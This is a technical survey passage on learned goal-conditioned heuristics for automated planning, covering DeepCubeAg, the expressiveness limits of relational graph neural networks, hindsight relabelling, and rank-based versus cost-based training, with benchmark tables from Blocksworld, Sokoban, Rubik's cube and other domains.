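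A fixed-goal network would have been enough for some of these goals. When the goal is a complete state of the cube, renaming the stickers turns it into the solved cube, as renumbering the items does in the pancake puzzle. DeepCubeA could then solve the renamed problem without retraining. Partial goals are a better test of DeepCubeAg because many states satisfy a partial goal, so renaming can't turn it into a goal with only one such state.

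### Goals described by rules

A person can describe a goal without listing its facts, for example as "a cross on every face" of the cube. Agostinelli and colleagues write such descriptions in answer set programming, a logic language in which a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy given rules. The solver generates a set, and A* uses the network to search for a state that contains it. If the search fails, the program rules out that set and the solver generates another.

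They tried eight goals, each from 100 starting states. The network had not trained specifically on any of them.

| Goal | Solved | Mean length | Sets of facts tried | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube: solved position | 100% | 24.41 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Cube: crosses on all six faces | 100% | 13.11 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Cube: cup shapes on four faces | 100% | 24.33 | 42.5 | 374.1 |
| Cube: a cup shape next to a spot | 100% | 17.99 | 27.7 | 241.1 |
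| Cube: checkerboards on opposite faces | 100% | 23.85 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Sokoban: no box can move | 100% | 35.15 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| Sokoban: the boxes form a larger box | 88% | 33.77 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Sokoban: boxes at the agent's four corners | 77% | 34.42 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

The results on the cross goal are good evidence that the network responds to the whole set of states that satisfy a goal. The solved cube has a cross on every face, so it satisfies this goal too, but DeepCubeAg reached a cross pattern in about half as many moves as it needed for the solved cube. It must have been heading for closer states that no one had specified individually.

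DeepCubeAg was slow on the cup shapes, searching for over six minutes on average, because most of the sets of facts that the solver proposed did not lead to a solution. Agostinelli and colleagues suggest that many of these sets described impossible cubes. A cube with ten white stickers is impossible, for instance, but the solver can rule it out only if someone has written a suitable constraint.

The failures on Sokoban may have a similar cause. The program stopped only after ruling out every set of facts that the solver could find, and the failed levels pictured in the paper did not have enough room to arrange the boxes. Some of the other failures could still be mistakes by the network, since running out of search budget does not prove that a goal is unreachable.

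Every training goal comes from a state that a random walk has just reached, so every example has a finite distance and the network has no way to learn to recognize unreachable goals. It may give an ordinary-looking estimate to a goal that requires pulling a box out of a corner, for example. Agostinelli and colleagues propose adding unreachable goals to the training data with very high target values. The delete-relaxation heuristics can already detect some unreachable goals, because they give an infinite value to any goal that is unreachable even if facts, once true, stay true.

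### Goals with exceptions, and newer software

The network's goal input can specify which facts must be true but not which must be false. For example, if the goal is a white cross with no yellow stickers on the white face, the solver can give the network only the facts that make up the cross. A* may then reach a cube that has the cross but also has a yellow sticker on that face.

In *A Conflict-Driven Approach for Reaching Goals Specified with Negation as Failure*, Agostinelli (2025) deals with this by checking why the state fails, then using the conflict to choose which facts to add before searching again. This gives much shorter paths than ignoring the conflicts and can also make the search much faster. Stating what must not be true can be far more efficient than listing every permitted alternative.

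Agostinelli's slides on domain-independent planning illustrate the difference with preliminary results from 2024. The goal was for every other sticker on the white face to differ in colour from the centre. Without negation, the solver had to choose a particular colour for each position, regardless of how far that arrangement was from the current cube. Across two sets of results, the program solved between 49% and 70% of the problems, with solutions averaging 6 to 12 moves. With negation and the conflict-driven method, it solved all of them in fewer than two moves on average. The network can stay the same in both cases, so how someone describes a goal can greatly affect the results even when the heuristic accepts it.

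*The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) presents DeepXube, a free program that brings these methods together. The user supplies code that generates problems, applies actions and checks whether a state satisfies a goal. DeepXube does not need a logical description of the actions, so it can also work on problems such as chemical synthesis, where the goal might be any molecule with certain properties.

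DeepXube also changes how the network gets its training data. DeepCubeAg trains only on the starting states of its random walks, while DeepXube can run a search on each training problem and learn from all the states that the search expands. If the search fails, DeepXube can use hindsight relabelling, which creates a new goal from one of the deepest states found. It can also begin with goals one random step away and double the maximum distance whenever it solves half of the problems. Finally, it can update estimates using the whole search tree instead of only a state's immediate neighbours. Agostinelli reports that this has produced heuristics that need fewer search steps.

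The paper describes the software but gives no benchmark results, so it does not show whether these changes reduce the disadvantage of accepting any goal. Agostinelli also warns that random walks may not produce useful problems in domains with many dead ends, because most walks get stuck before exploring much of the state space.

Changing the puzzle's size is a separate difficulty from changing the goal. A DeepCubeAg network trained on the 24-puzzle has too few inputs to encode even the starting position of a 35-puzzle.

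## What relational networks can and cannot represent

A fixed list of inputs limits the size of the problem and makes a network learn about each fact separately. In Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain, such a network learns nothing about "block a is on block d" from training on "block a is on block b".

*Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) introduced the relational graph neural network for planning. The network attaches its weights to relations such as "on", which are the same in every instance of a domain, instead of to individual facts.

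### From facts to a value

The input is a set of facts about the state and the goal. State facts keep their usual names, such as on(a,b), while goal facts get separate names, such as on_goal(b,a). A domain has a fixed list of relations, so its list of goal relations is fixed too, and a new goal changes only the facts in the input.

The network gives each object o a vector of numbers, f₀(o), which starts at zero. It then works in layers:

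1. For each fact q = p(o₁, …, oₘ), a small network for the relation p reads the vectors of the objects in the fact and produces a message for each of them:
(m(q,o₁), …, m(q,oₘ)) = MLP_p(fᵢ(o₁), …, fᵢ(oₘ)).
2. Each object combines the messages from all the facts that mention it, for example by adding them or taking the maximum, and updates its vector:
fᵢ₊₁(o) = fᵢ(o) + MLP_U(fᵢ(o), combined messages).
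3. After the last layer, L, the network adds up the objects' vectors and converts the total into a single estimate:
V(s) = MLP(Σ f_L(o)).

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network. The number of MLPs depends on the number of relations, not the number of objects, so the same weights work for three blocks or 300. The estimate is a goal-conditioned heuristic, h(s,g), because the input includes the goal facts.

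Suppose block a is on b, while b and c are on the table. The goal on(a,b) takes 0 actions because it is already true. The goal on(b,a) takes 4: unstack a, put it down, pick up b, and stack it on a. A network with one layer, one number per block and hand-picked weights can compute both values correctly. The fact on(x,y) sends +1 to x and −1 to y, on_goal(x,y) sends −1 to x and +1 to y, and all other facts send 0. The network adds up each block's messages and takes the absolute value.

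| Block | From on(a,b) | From on_goal(a,b) | Result, goal on(a,b) | From on_goal(b,a) | Result, goal on(b,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| b | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | | | 0 | | 4 |

The state and the weights are the same for both goals. But these particular weights do not make a good general heuristic. If c starts on top of a, they still give 4 for the goal on(b,a), but the true cost is 6. Training has to find weights that work across many states and goals.

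A relational network doesn't use objects' names, so renaming them consistently in the state and the goal leaves its estimate unchanged. This builds in the kind of relabelling that lets one pattern database serve several goals in the pancake puzzle. It can also shrink the learning problem. Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, calculate that a Gripper task with n balls has 6n states that differ in more than names. With 16 balls, that reduces about 10 million states to 96.

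A network that chooses actions has a similar problem with size, because the list of possible actions also changes with the objects. One solution is to score the states that the actions lead to. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) instead adds an object for each applicable action, so that the network can score all the actions at once, and trains the network with variants of hindsight relabelling.

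### Counting colours

Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2024), in *Return to Tradition*, replaced the deep network with a fixed procedure for extracting features and a simple model fitted to them. The procedure is colour refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm (1-WL). Chen (2025), in *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, describes the steps:

1. Draw a graph with a node for each object, each true fact and each goal fact. Link every fact to its objects, and label each link with the object's position in the fact.
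2. Give all objects one colour. Colour each fact by its relation and by whether it is a goal fact that is already true, a goal fact that is not yet true, or a true fact outside the goal.
3. In each round, give every node a new colour determined by its old colour and the colours and link labels of its neighbours. Nodes get the same new colour only if all of these match.
4. After a few rounds, count how many times each colour has appeared. These counts are the features.

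A linear model then multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds the results. In the three-block example, the goal on(b,a) produces one node with the colour "on, goal not yet true", and the goal on(a,b) produces none. With a weight of 4 on that colour and 0 on the rest, the model again gives the correct estimates.

The list of colours comes from the training problems, and the model ignores any colour not on it. New colours become more common as problems grow. If no training room held more than five packages, a room with 50 gets a colour that is not on the list. Chen and Thiébaux (2024), in *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning*, reduce this problem by recording only which colours a node's neighbours have, not how many neighbours have each. This loses some information but helps the model generalize. They also report that non-linear kernel models, which compare new problems with training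 examples in more flexible ways, generalize worse than linear ones in planning because they overfit to the range of costs in the training data.

Chen's 2025 study used over a million planning runs to compare settings for this method, including the refinement algorithm, the number of rounds, how redundant features are removed and how the model is fitted. The best settings kept the model small and fast instead of letting it draw as many distinctions as possible. Chen also found no strong, statistically significant correlation between measures of training success and planning performance, so low training error is a poor guide to how well a heuristic will work in search.

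### What colour refinement cannot separate

Colour refinement gives the same result for some different graphs, such as a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles. In both graphs, all the nodes start with the same colour and each has two neighbours. Every node therefore gets the same new colour in each round, so the number of nodes of each colour never differs between the two graphs.

Message-passing networks have the same limitation. If two nodes have the same vector and receive the same messages, they still have the same vector after the update. Two groups independently proved in 2019 that if colour refinement cannot distinguish two graphs, a message-passing network gives both the same output, whatever its weights. Horčík and Šír (2024) state this result in *Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks in Planning Domains*.

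They also give an example from Blocksworld. The goal is to have c on a and f on d, and the two states each have two towers:

| | Towers, from bottom to top | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | a, b, c and d, e, f | 12 |
| State 2 | d, b, c and a, e, f | 10 |

In state 1, each tower takes three moves, with two actions per move. The top block has to move to the table, then the middle block has to move off the bottom one, and then the top block can move onto the bottom block. In state 2, once f and e are on the table, c can move directly onto a, which saves one move.

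If we link two blocks whenever one is on the other now or should be in the goal, state 1 gives two triangles and state 2 gives a ring of six. A message-passing network therefore gives both states the same value. If the two states appear equally often in the training data, the average error on them is at least 1, however much data is added.

Logic gives another way to describe the limit. C2 is first-order logic with only two variables, which a formula may reuse, plus counting phrases such as "there are at least three". Colour refinement can separate two graphs exactly when some C2 sentence is true of one and false of the other. State 1, unlike State 2, contains three blocks x, y and z such that y is on x, z is on y, and the goal requires z to be on x. Describing this difference takes three variables, because reusing x for the third block would lose track of the first.

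Some relational networks cannot even make every distinction that C2 can. Chen (2025), in *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning*, uses an example with two objects, one relation q, and the goal q(a,b) and q(b,a). One state satisfies the goal, while the other contains q(a,a) and q(b,b) instead and is two actions away. In both states, each object appears once in each position of q, and the object in the other position has an identical vector, so the network gives both states the same output. Chen trained a network on only these two states for 10,000 steps, and its average error never fell below 1, the error from predicting 1 for both.

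### Which domains have this problem

Drexler and colleagues checked every reachable state in small instances of 18 benchmark domains. In seven domains, they found pairs of states that have different true costs but that colour refinement cannot distinguish. In the table, states that differ only in objects' names count as one. The last column gives the results when the input also marks whether each goal fact is currently true.

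| Domain | Distinct states | Conflicting pairs | Conflicting pairs with goal facts marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 38 million | 537 | 273 |
| Blocksworld, three action schemas | 133,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Blocksworld, four action schemas | 110,000 | 27 | 0 |
| Ferry | 4,000 | 36 | 0 |
| Grid (keys and locked doors) | 370,000 | 38 | 20 |
| Logistics | 38,000 | 131 | 94 |
| Satellite | 8 million | 4,226 | 762 |

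The conflicts are rare in these instances, but the errors they cause can be large. In one Logistics example, package 1 must end up in city 1 and package 2 in city 2, and each city has a truck. The plan needs two unload actions if each package is already in the right city's truck, but eight actions if the packages are swapped. Colour refinement can detect that each truck holds a package, but not whether it is the right one.

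Horčík and Šír tested 22 domains by running networks with random weights on random states from larger instances. They looked for pairs of states with different true costs but identical outputs. The domains with the most such pairs, including Sokoban, have relations among three or more objects. With the simplest encoding, Sokoban averaged 645 such pairs per instance.

The two studies disagree about some domains. For example, Drexler and colleagues found conflicts in Barman but not in Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, while Horčík and Šír found them in Rovers but not in Barman. Finding no conflicts in a sample does not prove that a domain has none. Drexler and colleagues suspect that their Rovers instances were not varied enough.

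### Adding information to the input

The simplest remedy is to mark which goal facts are already true, as in the table above. This removed all the cost conflicts in Ferry and in the Blocksworld instances that Drexler and colleagues tested. It does not help with the two-tower example, because neither goal fact is true in either state.

A person can also do some of the reasoning in advance by adding derived facts. In Grid, a key opens a lock if both have the same shape, so checking this involves the key, the lock and the shape. A derived fact opens(key, lock) involves only the key and the lock. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) uses derived facts to get around the limits of C2. But someone has to work out which facts each domain needs.

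A more general option is to give vectors to groups of objects. Networks that use triples are as expressive as C3, which allows three variables. A related procedure that colours pairs is equally expressive, and it removed every conflict that Drexler and colleagues found. But 50 objects form 125,000 triples, and the time to pass messages between triples grows with the fourth power of the number of objects.

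*Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) presents a less computationally demanding network called R-GNN[1]. It uses pairs of objects, and 50 objects form only 2,500 pairs. The pairs (x,y) and (y,z) send messages to (x,z) only if x and y appear together in some fact and y and z also appear together in some fact, which limits the number of messages.

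They compared it with the plain relational network and with two other pair-based networks that allow every such combination. They trained all four on small instances and tested them on larger ones without search. At each step, the policy moved to the unvisited neighbouring state with the lowest estimate. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

| Domain | Plain network | R-GNN[1] | All combinations | Edge Transformer (all combinations, using attention) |
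|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 50% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Grid | 45% | 75% | 50% | 5% |
| Visiting grid cells given by coordinates | 25% | 100% | 95% | 15% |
| Gripper | 100% | 61% | 100% | 22% |

The extra messages helped in a simpler test, where a robot had to cross a small grid with blocked cells and the facts gave each cell by its x and y coordinates. The plain network could compute only something like Manhattan distance, which ignores the obstacles, and solved 60% of the problems. R-GNN[1] could pass messages from cell to cell along the open path and solved all of them.

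### Letting a search do part of the work

Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, combine the network with a small search. The program searches forward from the current state and keeps only states that make some fact true for the first time in that search. The network chooses among these states, and the policy can jump directly to the chosen state, even if it is many actions away. In a delivery domain, picking up and delivering n packages takes 2n jumps, whatever the size of the map. The network no longer has to represent how to get from one place to another, which can reduce the need for features beyond C2.

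Earlier versions ran the network separately on each state the search reached. The 2026 version puts the whole search tree into one input. It adds an object for each state and includes only the facts that differ from the current state. This cuts memory use by more than a factor of ten.

The search can still require a lot of computation. The largest Blocksworld problem in one benchmark has 488 blocks and therefore about 238,000 possible "on" facts. A version that needs less computation usually treats a fact as new only if it is new for one of its objects, ignoring which other objects of the same type are involved. The number of states it keeps then grows with the number of objects instead of the number of facts, but it loses the full search's guarantee of solving certain simple problems.

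### Distance and the number of layers

A second limit is the number of layers. In each layer, information travels only between objects that appear in the same fact. With the 30 layers that Ståhlberg and colleagues used for R-GNN[1], an object's final vector depends only on facts within 30 steps of it.

Suppose a robot is in room 75 of a 300-room corridor, and the facts state which rooms are adjacent. The robot needs 75 moves to reach room 150 and 125 to reach room 200, but a plain relational network with 30 layers gives the same estimate for both goals. The facts at(robot, room 75) and at_goal(robot, room 150) connect the two rooms through the robot, but no object is close enough to both ends of the stretch between them for its vector to depend on the stretch's length. Changing the goal moves some empty rooms from one side of the goal to the other without changing how many rooms of each kind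 there are. The estimate is also the same whether the robot first steps towards the goal or away from it, so a greedy policy cannot use it to choose between the two moves.

This limit does not show up on short corridors, so a network can perform perfectly in training and still fail on larger instances. Adding layers extends its reach but takes more computation. If all the layers share weights, the network can run more of them on a larger problem, but its estimates may become unreliable at a depth it never trained on. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) suggests adding informative attributes to objects and links instead of adding layers.

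Colour counting often has an even shorter range. Links in its graph run only between objects and facts, so information takes two rounds to get from one object to the next. The four rounds in the original method therefore cover a distance of two facts. More rounds would extend the range, but they also produce more specific colours, which are less likely to reappear in new problems.

### Representing a heuristic and learning it

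The impossibility results hold for any training method and any amount of data, but they concern exact values, which a planner often doesn't need. In the two-tower example, the best first move in both states is to put a top block on the table. In the experiments of Ståhlberg and colleagues, the plain network solved all 39 Blocksworld test problems, although Blocksworld is one of the domains with conflicts. Finding shortest plans in Blocksworld is also NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no network that runs in polynomial time can give exact costs for every instance, however many variables its logic allows.

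The positive results are also limited. Horčík and Šír cite a theorem that, for any size limit, some network can separate all the graphs within that limit that C2 can separate. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this network, or that the network will work on larger graphs.

Of the pair-based networks, the two that allow every combination can in theory represent more than R-GNN[1], but both did worse in Logistics, Grid and the coordinate domain. Ståhlberg and colleagues suggest that the relevant combinations are easier to learn when the input contains fewer combinations overall. They attribute R-GNN[1]'s drop in performance in Gripper to the number of messages, which slowed training. The Edge Transformer may have done badly because the size of the values its attention mechanism produces changes with the number of objects. *State Encodings for GNN-Based Lifted Planners*,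 a broader comparison by Horčik, Šír and colleagues, found that the smallest encoding worked best overall because it was fast to evaluate and still gave an informative heuristic.

In principle, a message-passing network can learn to act as a heuristic generator. In *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning*, Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2023) prove that such networks can imitate the calculation of h-max and h-add if the input graph lists every possible fact and action. They also prove that this is impossible with their more compact graph, which contains action schemas instead of individual actions. They note that the positive result does not show how well a trained network will generalize.

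## Experiments on training choices within a domain

Networks with the same architecture can generalize very differently depending on which goals appear in their training data and which values they learn to predict. Several studies have kept the planning domain fixed and varied one of these choices.

### Relabelling failed attempts

Hindsight relabelling turns a failed attempt into a success for another goal. Ståhlberg and Geffner compared three ways of choosing that goal:

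- State relabelling uses every fact in the final state.
- Propositional relabelling uses whichever facts from the original goal are true in the final state.
- Lifted relabelling replaces the objects in the original goal with variables, then finds objects that fit as much of this pattern as possible.

In their example, the goal is a tower with b1 on b2, b2 on b3, and b3 on b4. The lifted patterns are "X on Y, Y on Z, Z on W", "X on Y, Y on Z" and "X on Y", where each letter stands for a different block. The program leaves out "X on Y, Z on W" because two separate stacks may have little to do with building a single tower. The methods give different goals for the following three final states:

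| Final state (other blocks on the table) | State relabelling | Propositional relabelling | Lifted relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| b2 on b3 | every fact in the state | b2 on b3 | b2 on b3 |
| b4 on b2, b2 on b3 | every fact in the state | b2 on b3 | b4 on b2, b2 on b3 |
| b4 on b1, b1 on b3 | every fact in the state | none | b4 on b1, b1 on b3 |

In the last row, no part of the requested tower exists, so propositional relabelling produces no training example from the attempt. Lifted relabelling still produces an example of how to build a three-block tower. State relabelling can use any attempt, but its goals may be harder than the original because they specify the position of every block. These goals also include facts that no action can change, such as which grid cells are adjacent.

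Ståhlberg and Geffner trained relational networks on small instances and tested them on larger ones. In Blocksworld, for example, the training instances had 2 to 14 blocks and the test instances had 20 to 50. For each method and domain, they trained ten networks from different random seeds, for up to 12 hours each, and kept the one that did best on a validation set. In the tests, the program followed a greedy policy for up to 1,000 steps and could not revisit a state.

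State relabelling solved 51.0% of the 1,500 tests, propositional relabelling 82.4% and lifted relabelling 78.6%. The classical planner LAMA, which can backtrack, solved 80.8%. However, the 1,500 tests cover only ten domains. Five of these count twice because Ståhlberg and Geffner repeated the training without the largest instances. Counting each domain once, with the full training set, gives these results out of 100 tests per domain:

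| Domain | State | Propositional | Lifted | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gripper | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Miconic (a lift with passengers) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 74 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 59 | 100 | 56 | 24 |
| Childsnack without allergies | 53 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Visitall (visiting every grid cell) | 49 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
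| Reward (collecting rewards on a grid) | 0 | 72 | 58 | 99 |
| Delivery | 0 | 11 | 12 | 99 |
| Hiking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| All ten | 53.3% | 77.1% | 72.6% | 71.3% |

Propositional relabelling's lead over LAMA comes entirely from Spanner and the two versions of Childsnack. LAMA did at least as well in the other seven domains. However, the learned policies found shorter plans in Blocksworld, averaging 97 actions with lifted relabelling, compared with 233 for LAMA's first plans.

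Propositional and lifted relabelling have an advantage partly because their goals become harder as the network improves. Early attempts produce goals with one or two facts, while later attempts produce larger towers. State relabelling uses complete states as goals from the start. In Blocksworld, lifted relabelling reached nearly 100% coverage in the fewest training episodes and varied least between seeds, while state relabelling needed the most episodes.

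### Why relabelling fails in some domains

In Delivery, a truck must take several packages to the same place but can carry only one at a time. Random attempts sometimes delivered one package but hardly ever two, so most of the networks learned to deliver only one. Useful attempts were even rarer in Hiking, where none of the methods solved any tests.

Relabelling has a different problem in Childsnack, where the program makes sandwiches for children, some of whom cannot eat gluten. If it uses the gluten-free ingredients for the other children, it can no longer achieve the original goal, but relabelling treats the attempt as a success because some children now have sandwiches. The training data therefore contains no examples showing that wasting these ingredients is a mistake. Lifted relabelling solved every test without allergies but only 56% of those with them. Propositional relabelling solved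 every test of both kinds, but Ståhlberg and Geffner attribute its success on the tests with allergies to picking the best of ten networks.

Maze, which was tested separately from the other ten domains, exposes a weakness of propositional relabelling. The goal is to reach one location, so an attempt that ends anywhere else has achieved no part of it. The shortest training route takes about 65 steps and each attempt lasts at most 100, so random wandering is unlikely to succeed. After 120 hours of training across ten runs, propositional relabelling had not found one successful attempt. Lifted relabelling, which treats whatever location the program reached as the goal, consistently achieved 100% coverage.

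Aichmüller and colleagues note that relabelling works best when a goal splits into smaller ones, which is not possible in every domain. Their method keeps the original goals and uses weighted A* to search for plans during training. When it finds one, the plan's remaining length is an upper bound on the estimated cost of each action along it. Actions that lead to a dead end get a fixed penalty. This would only partly fix Childsnack, because the method counts a state as a dead end only if no action is possible, and a program that has run out of gluten-free ingredients can still move trays.

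*REAP* (Swoboda and Geffner, 2026) uses a similar method for a robot arm that rearranges objects in cluttered spaces. The symbolic description leaves out most of the geometry, so a motion planner checks whether the arm can carry out each action. Training penalizes the actions that fail this check. On 300 tabletop problems, greedy best-first search with the learned values solved 95.9%, compared with 76.7% for h-FF. An earlier learned heuristic, trained only on successful plans, solved 51.0%. It also used a different description of the state, so the lack of failed actions in its training may not explain the whole gap.

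### Learning costs or learning an order

A common way to train a heuristic is to have an optimal planner solve small problems, then fit a network to the exact remaining cost from each state along the plans. Greedy best-first search, however, uses only the order of the estimates, so doubling or squaring them all would not change which state it expands next. *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2016) found that how well a heuristic orders states is a better sign of its quality for greedy search than its squared error.

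Training on exact costs can go wrong even in the simple delivery domain. With the robot in A, the package in B and the goal "package in D", the optimal plan passes through states with costs 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A network could learn all six values perfectly and still estimate 0 for "robot in C, package in B", which is not on the plan and has a true cost of 5. Greedy search would then move the robot on to C without the package. Chen and Thiébaux illustrate the same problem and note that greedy search would follow the plan directly if it used a ranking with no training error.

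Hao, Trevizan and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings*, define a suitable ranking. If an optimal plan passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the learned function r must satisfy

r(sᵢ) < r(sᵢ₋₁) and r(sᵢ) < r(t) for every other successor t of sᵢ₋₁.

Each state on the plan then ranks ahead of everything else in the queue when the search reaches it. In the delivery example, "robot in B, package held" must rank ahead of "robot in C, package in B", but their exact heuristic values do not matter. Many functions meet these conditions, but only one gives the exact costs.

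This freedom can help on larger problems. Suppose a network underestimates every long distance by 20%. For two neighbouring states that are 100 and 99 steps from the goal, it predicts 80 and 79.2, so both errors are about 20 but the order is correct. Another network might predict 98 and 101. Its errors are only 2, but it reverses the order and misdirects the search. The order can also depend on rules that hold for problems of any size. When the robot and package are in the same room, picking the package up is better than walking past it whether there are four rooms or 400, although the distances to the goal are very different.

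Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* that computing a perfect ranking is as hard as solving the problem. But an imperfect ranking may be easier to learn, and more useful to the search, than imperfect cost estimates.

### How much rankings help

Chrestien and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on costs and on rankings. For each state sᵢ on an optimal plan and each competing state sⱼ in the queue, their ranking loss for greedy search adds

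log(1 + exp(h(sᵢ) − h(sⱼ))),

which is large when the competing state looks better. The version for A* also includes the cost of reaching each state.

They also tested a simpler ranking that compares only neighbouring states on the plan. This makes it possible to estimate how much of the improvement comes from ranking itself and how much from adding states off the plan. These are the percentages of problems solved with greedy best-first search:

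| Test | Exact costs, plan states only | Ranking, plan states only | Ranking, with states off the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 76 | 79 | 85 |
| Sokoban, 6 boxes (trained on 3) | 51 | 56 | 71 |
| Sokoban, 7 boxes (trained on 3) | 43 | 48 | 49 |
| Maze, 60 × 60 (trained on 15 × 15) | 34 | 36 | 48 |
| Sliding tiles, 7 × 7 (trained on 5 × 5) | 32 | 35 | 36 |

In the first, second and fourth rows, most of the improvement came from adding states off the plan. Exact-cost training could include these states too, but a planner would first have to find an optimal solution from each one. Training a ranking only requires knowing that the plan does not pass through them.

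Hao and colleagues get similar information from fewer comparisons because the rest follow from the ones they make. If state x ranks ahead of y and y ahead of z, then x ranks ahead of z. When every state has b successors and the plan has n actions, they need about bn comparisons, while the method of Chrestien and colleagues uses (b − 1)(n² + n)/2. With ten successors and 50 actions, that is about 500 comparisons instead of 11,475.

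The experiments tested the three targets with GOOSE, a graph neural network, on the learning track of the 2023 planning competition. All the training problems were about the same size as the easy test problems.

| Test problems (300 per level) | Exact costs | Ranking, Chrestien and colleagues' method | Ranking, Hao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 252 | 258 | 266 |
| Medium | 77 | 111 | 137 |
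| Hard | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 345 | 389 | 421 |

Of the 76 additional problems that Hao and colleagues' method solved, 60 were medium and only two were hard. Ranking therefore helped the network generalize to somewhat larger problems but made little difference on the largest. The h-FF heuristic, which needs no training, solved 430 problems in total. Ranking usually led to fewer expansions than h-FF, but the network took longer to evaluate each state.

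The advantage of ranking also depends on the network and the domain. With another network, STRIPS-HGN, training with Hao and colleagues' ranking method solved 307 problems, training on exact costs solved 233, and training with Chrestien and colleagues' ranking method solved 111. Training with Chrestien and colleagues' method did not converge in two domains. In *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics*, Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues (2023) also found that this method did worse than cost-based training in Blocksworld. It solved no instances in Visitall, where cost-trained networks solved most of them.

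The gain was smaller with linear models fitted to colour counts. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2024) report in *Graph Learning for Planning* that these models solved 520 of the 900 competition problems when trained on a ranking and 502 when trained on exact costs. They conclude that no single training target is best for every domain.

A ranking also loses information that can matter when there are several goals. Chrestien and colleagues note that their heuristic is not "goal-aware", meaning that its value need not be 0 at a goal state. The network can still take the goal as an input, but training compares only states that share a goal, so the values for different goals may be on different scales. A robot could not use a score of 5 for one charging point and 7 for another to determine which is closer.

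### Learning the value of each action

A program can also learn to compare actions directly. Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning*, argue that this is easier than learning a value function, because a ranking has to be consistent only locally rather than everywhere.

Choosing actions with an action-value function, Q(s,a), is also faster than with a state-value function, V(s), because the network does not have to evaluate every successor state. Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) found in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* that Q(s,a) was 4 to 18 times faster on average, depending on the architecture.

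An initial attempt to train Q(s,a) on optimal plans generalized badly. In the delivery domain, if the robot and package are both in B and the goal is "package in D", the plan picks up the package and the remaining cost is 4. Training gives the network a target of 4 for this action but no targets for moving to A or C. The network can predict 4 for all three actions without any training error, which leaves it no basis for choosing between them. On average, the relational network's estimates for the planner's chosen actions were off by only 0.54, but its estimates for the other actions differed from its estimates for the chosen ones by only 0.71.

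Müller and colleagues solved this by adding a penalty for each action aᵢ that the planner did not choose:

loss = |h\*(s) − Q(s,a\*)| + Σ max(0, B − Q(s,aᵢ)), with B = h\*(s) + 1,

where a\* is the planner's action. In the example, B is 5, so the network pays a penalty if it gives either move a value below 5. A second version raises B when an admissible heuristic shows that an action must cost even more.

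These penalties can make some estimates wrong by design. If two packages are equally good to pick up first, the function must still give a higher estimate to the one the planner did not pick up first. The function therefore works partly as a ranking, which is enough for a greedy policy.

On seven domains from the 2023 competition, the two versions of action values solved 57.9% and 59.7% of the tests on average, compared with 27.0% for state values and 54.9% for LAMA when it stopped at its first plan. The one-minute limit per problem favoured action values, which are faster. But action values also did better in a separate test that limited the number of steps instead of the time, so speed was not the only reason for their better results.

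It is less clear that action values are inherently better than state values. The penalties gave the action-value network information that other actions were worse, but the state-value network got no equivalent information about neighbouring states. A fairer comparison would add similar penalties to the state values.

### New objects and new forms of goal

In most of these studies, an unseen goal has the same form as the training goals but involves new objects. For example, a network trained on towers of up to 14 blocks might have to build a tower of 50. The starting state and the number of objects change along with the goal.

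*On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict the next state in a plan, both on new configurations of sizes seen in training and on larger instances. This isolates the effect of size, but the start and goal still change together. Swoboda and Geffner's robot experiments vary the number of objects, the plan length and the arrangement, but not the form of the goal.

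A change in the form of the goal could be much harder to handle. Suppose a network trains only on goals that ask for one tower:

| New goal | What is new |
|---|---|
| one tower made of different blocks | the objects |
| two separate towers | how the goal facts fit together |
| "nothing is on top of block b" | the type of goal fact |

The relational network should fail on the last goal because its weights for "clear" as a goal would still have their random starting values. A model based on colour counts would ignore the new goal fact because its colour did not appear in training. For the goal of two towers, the network would have all the weights it needs, but only an experiment could show whether it generalizes to this goal.

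Researchers often treat a change in the form of the goal as a new domain. For example, *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) treats clearing a block, stacking one pair of blocks and building a tower as three domains and learns a separate policy for each.

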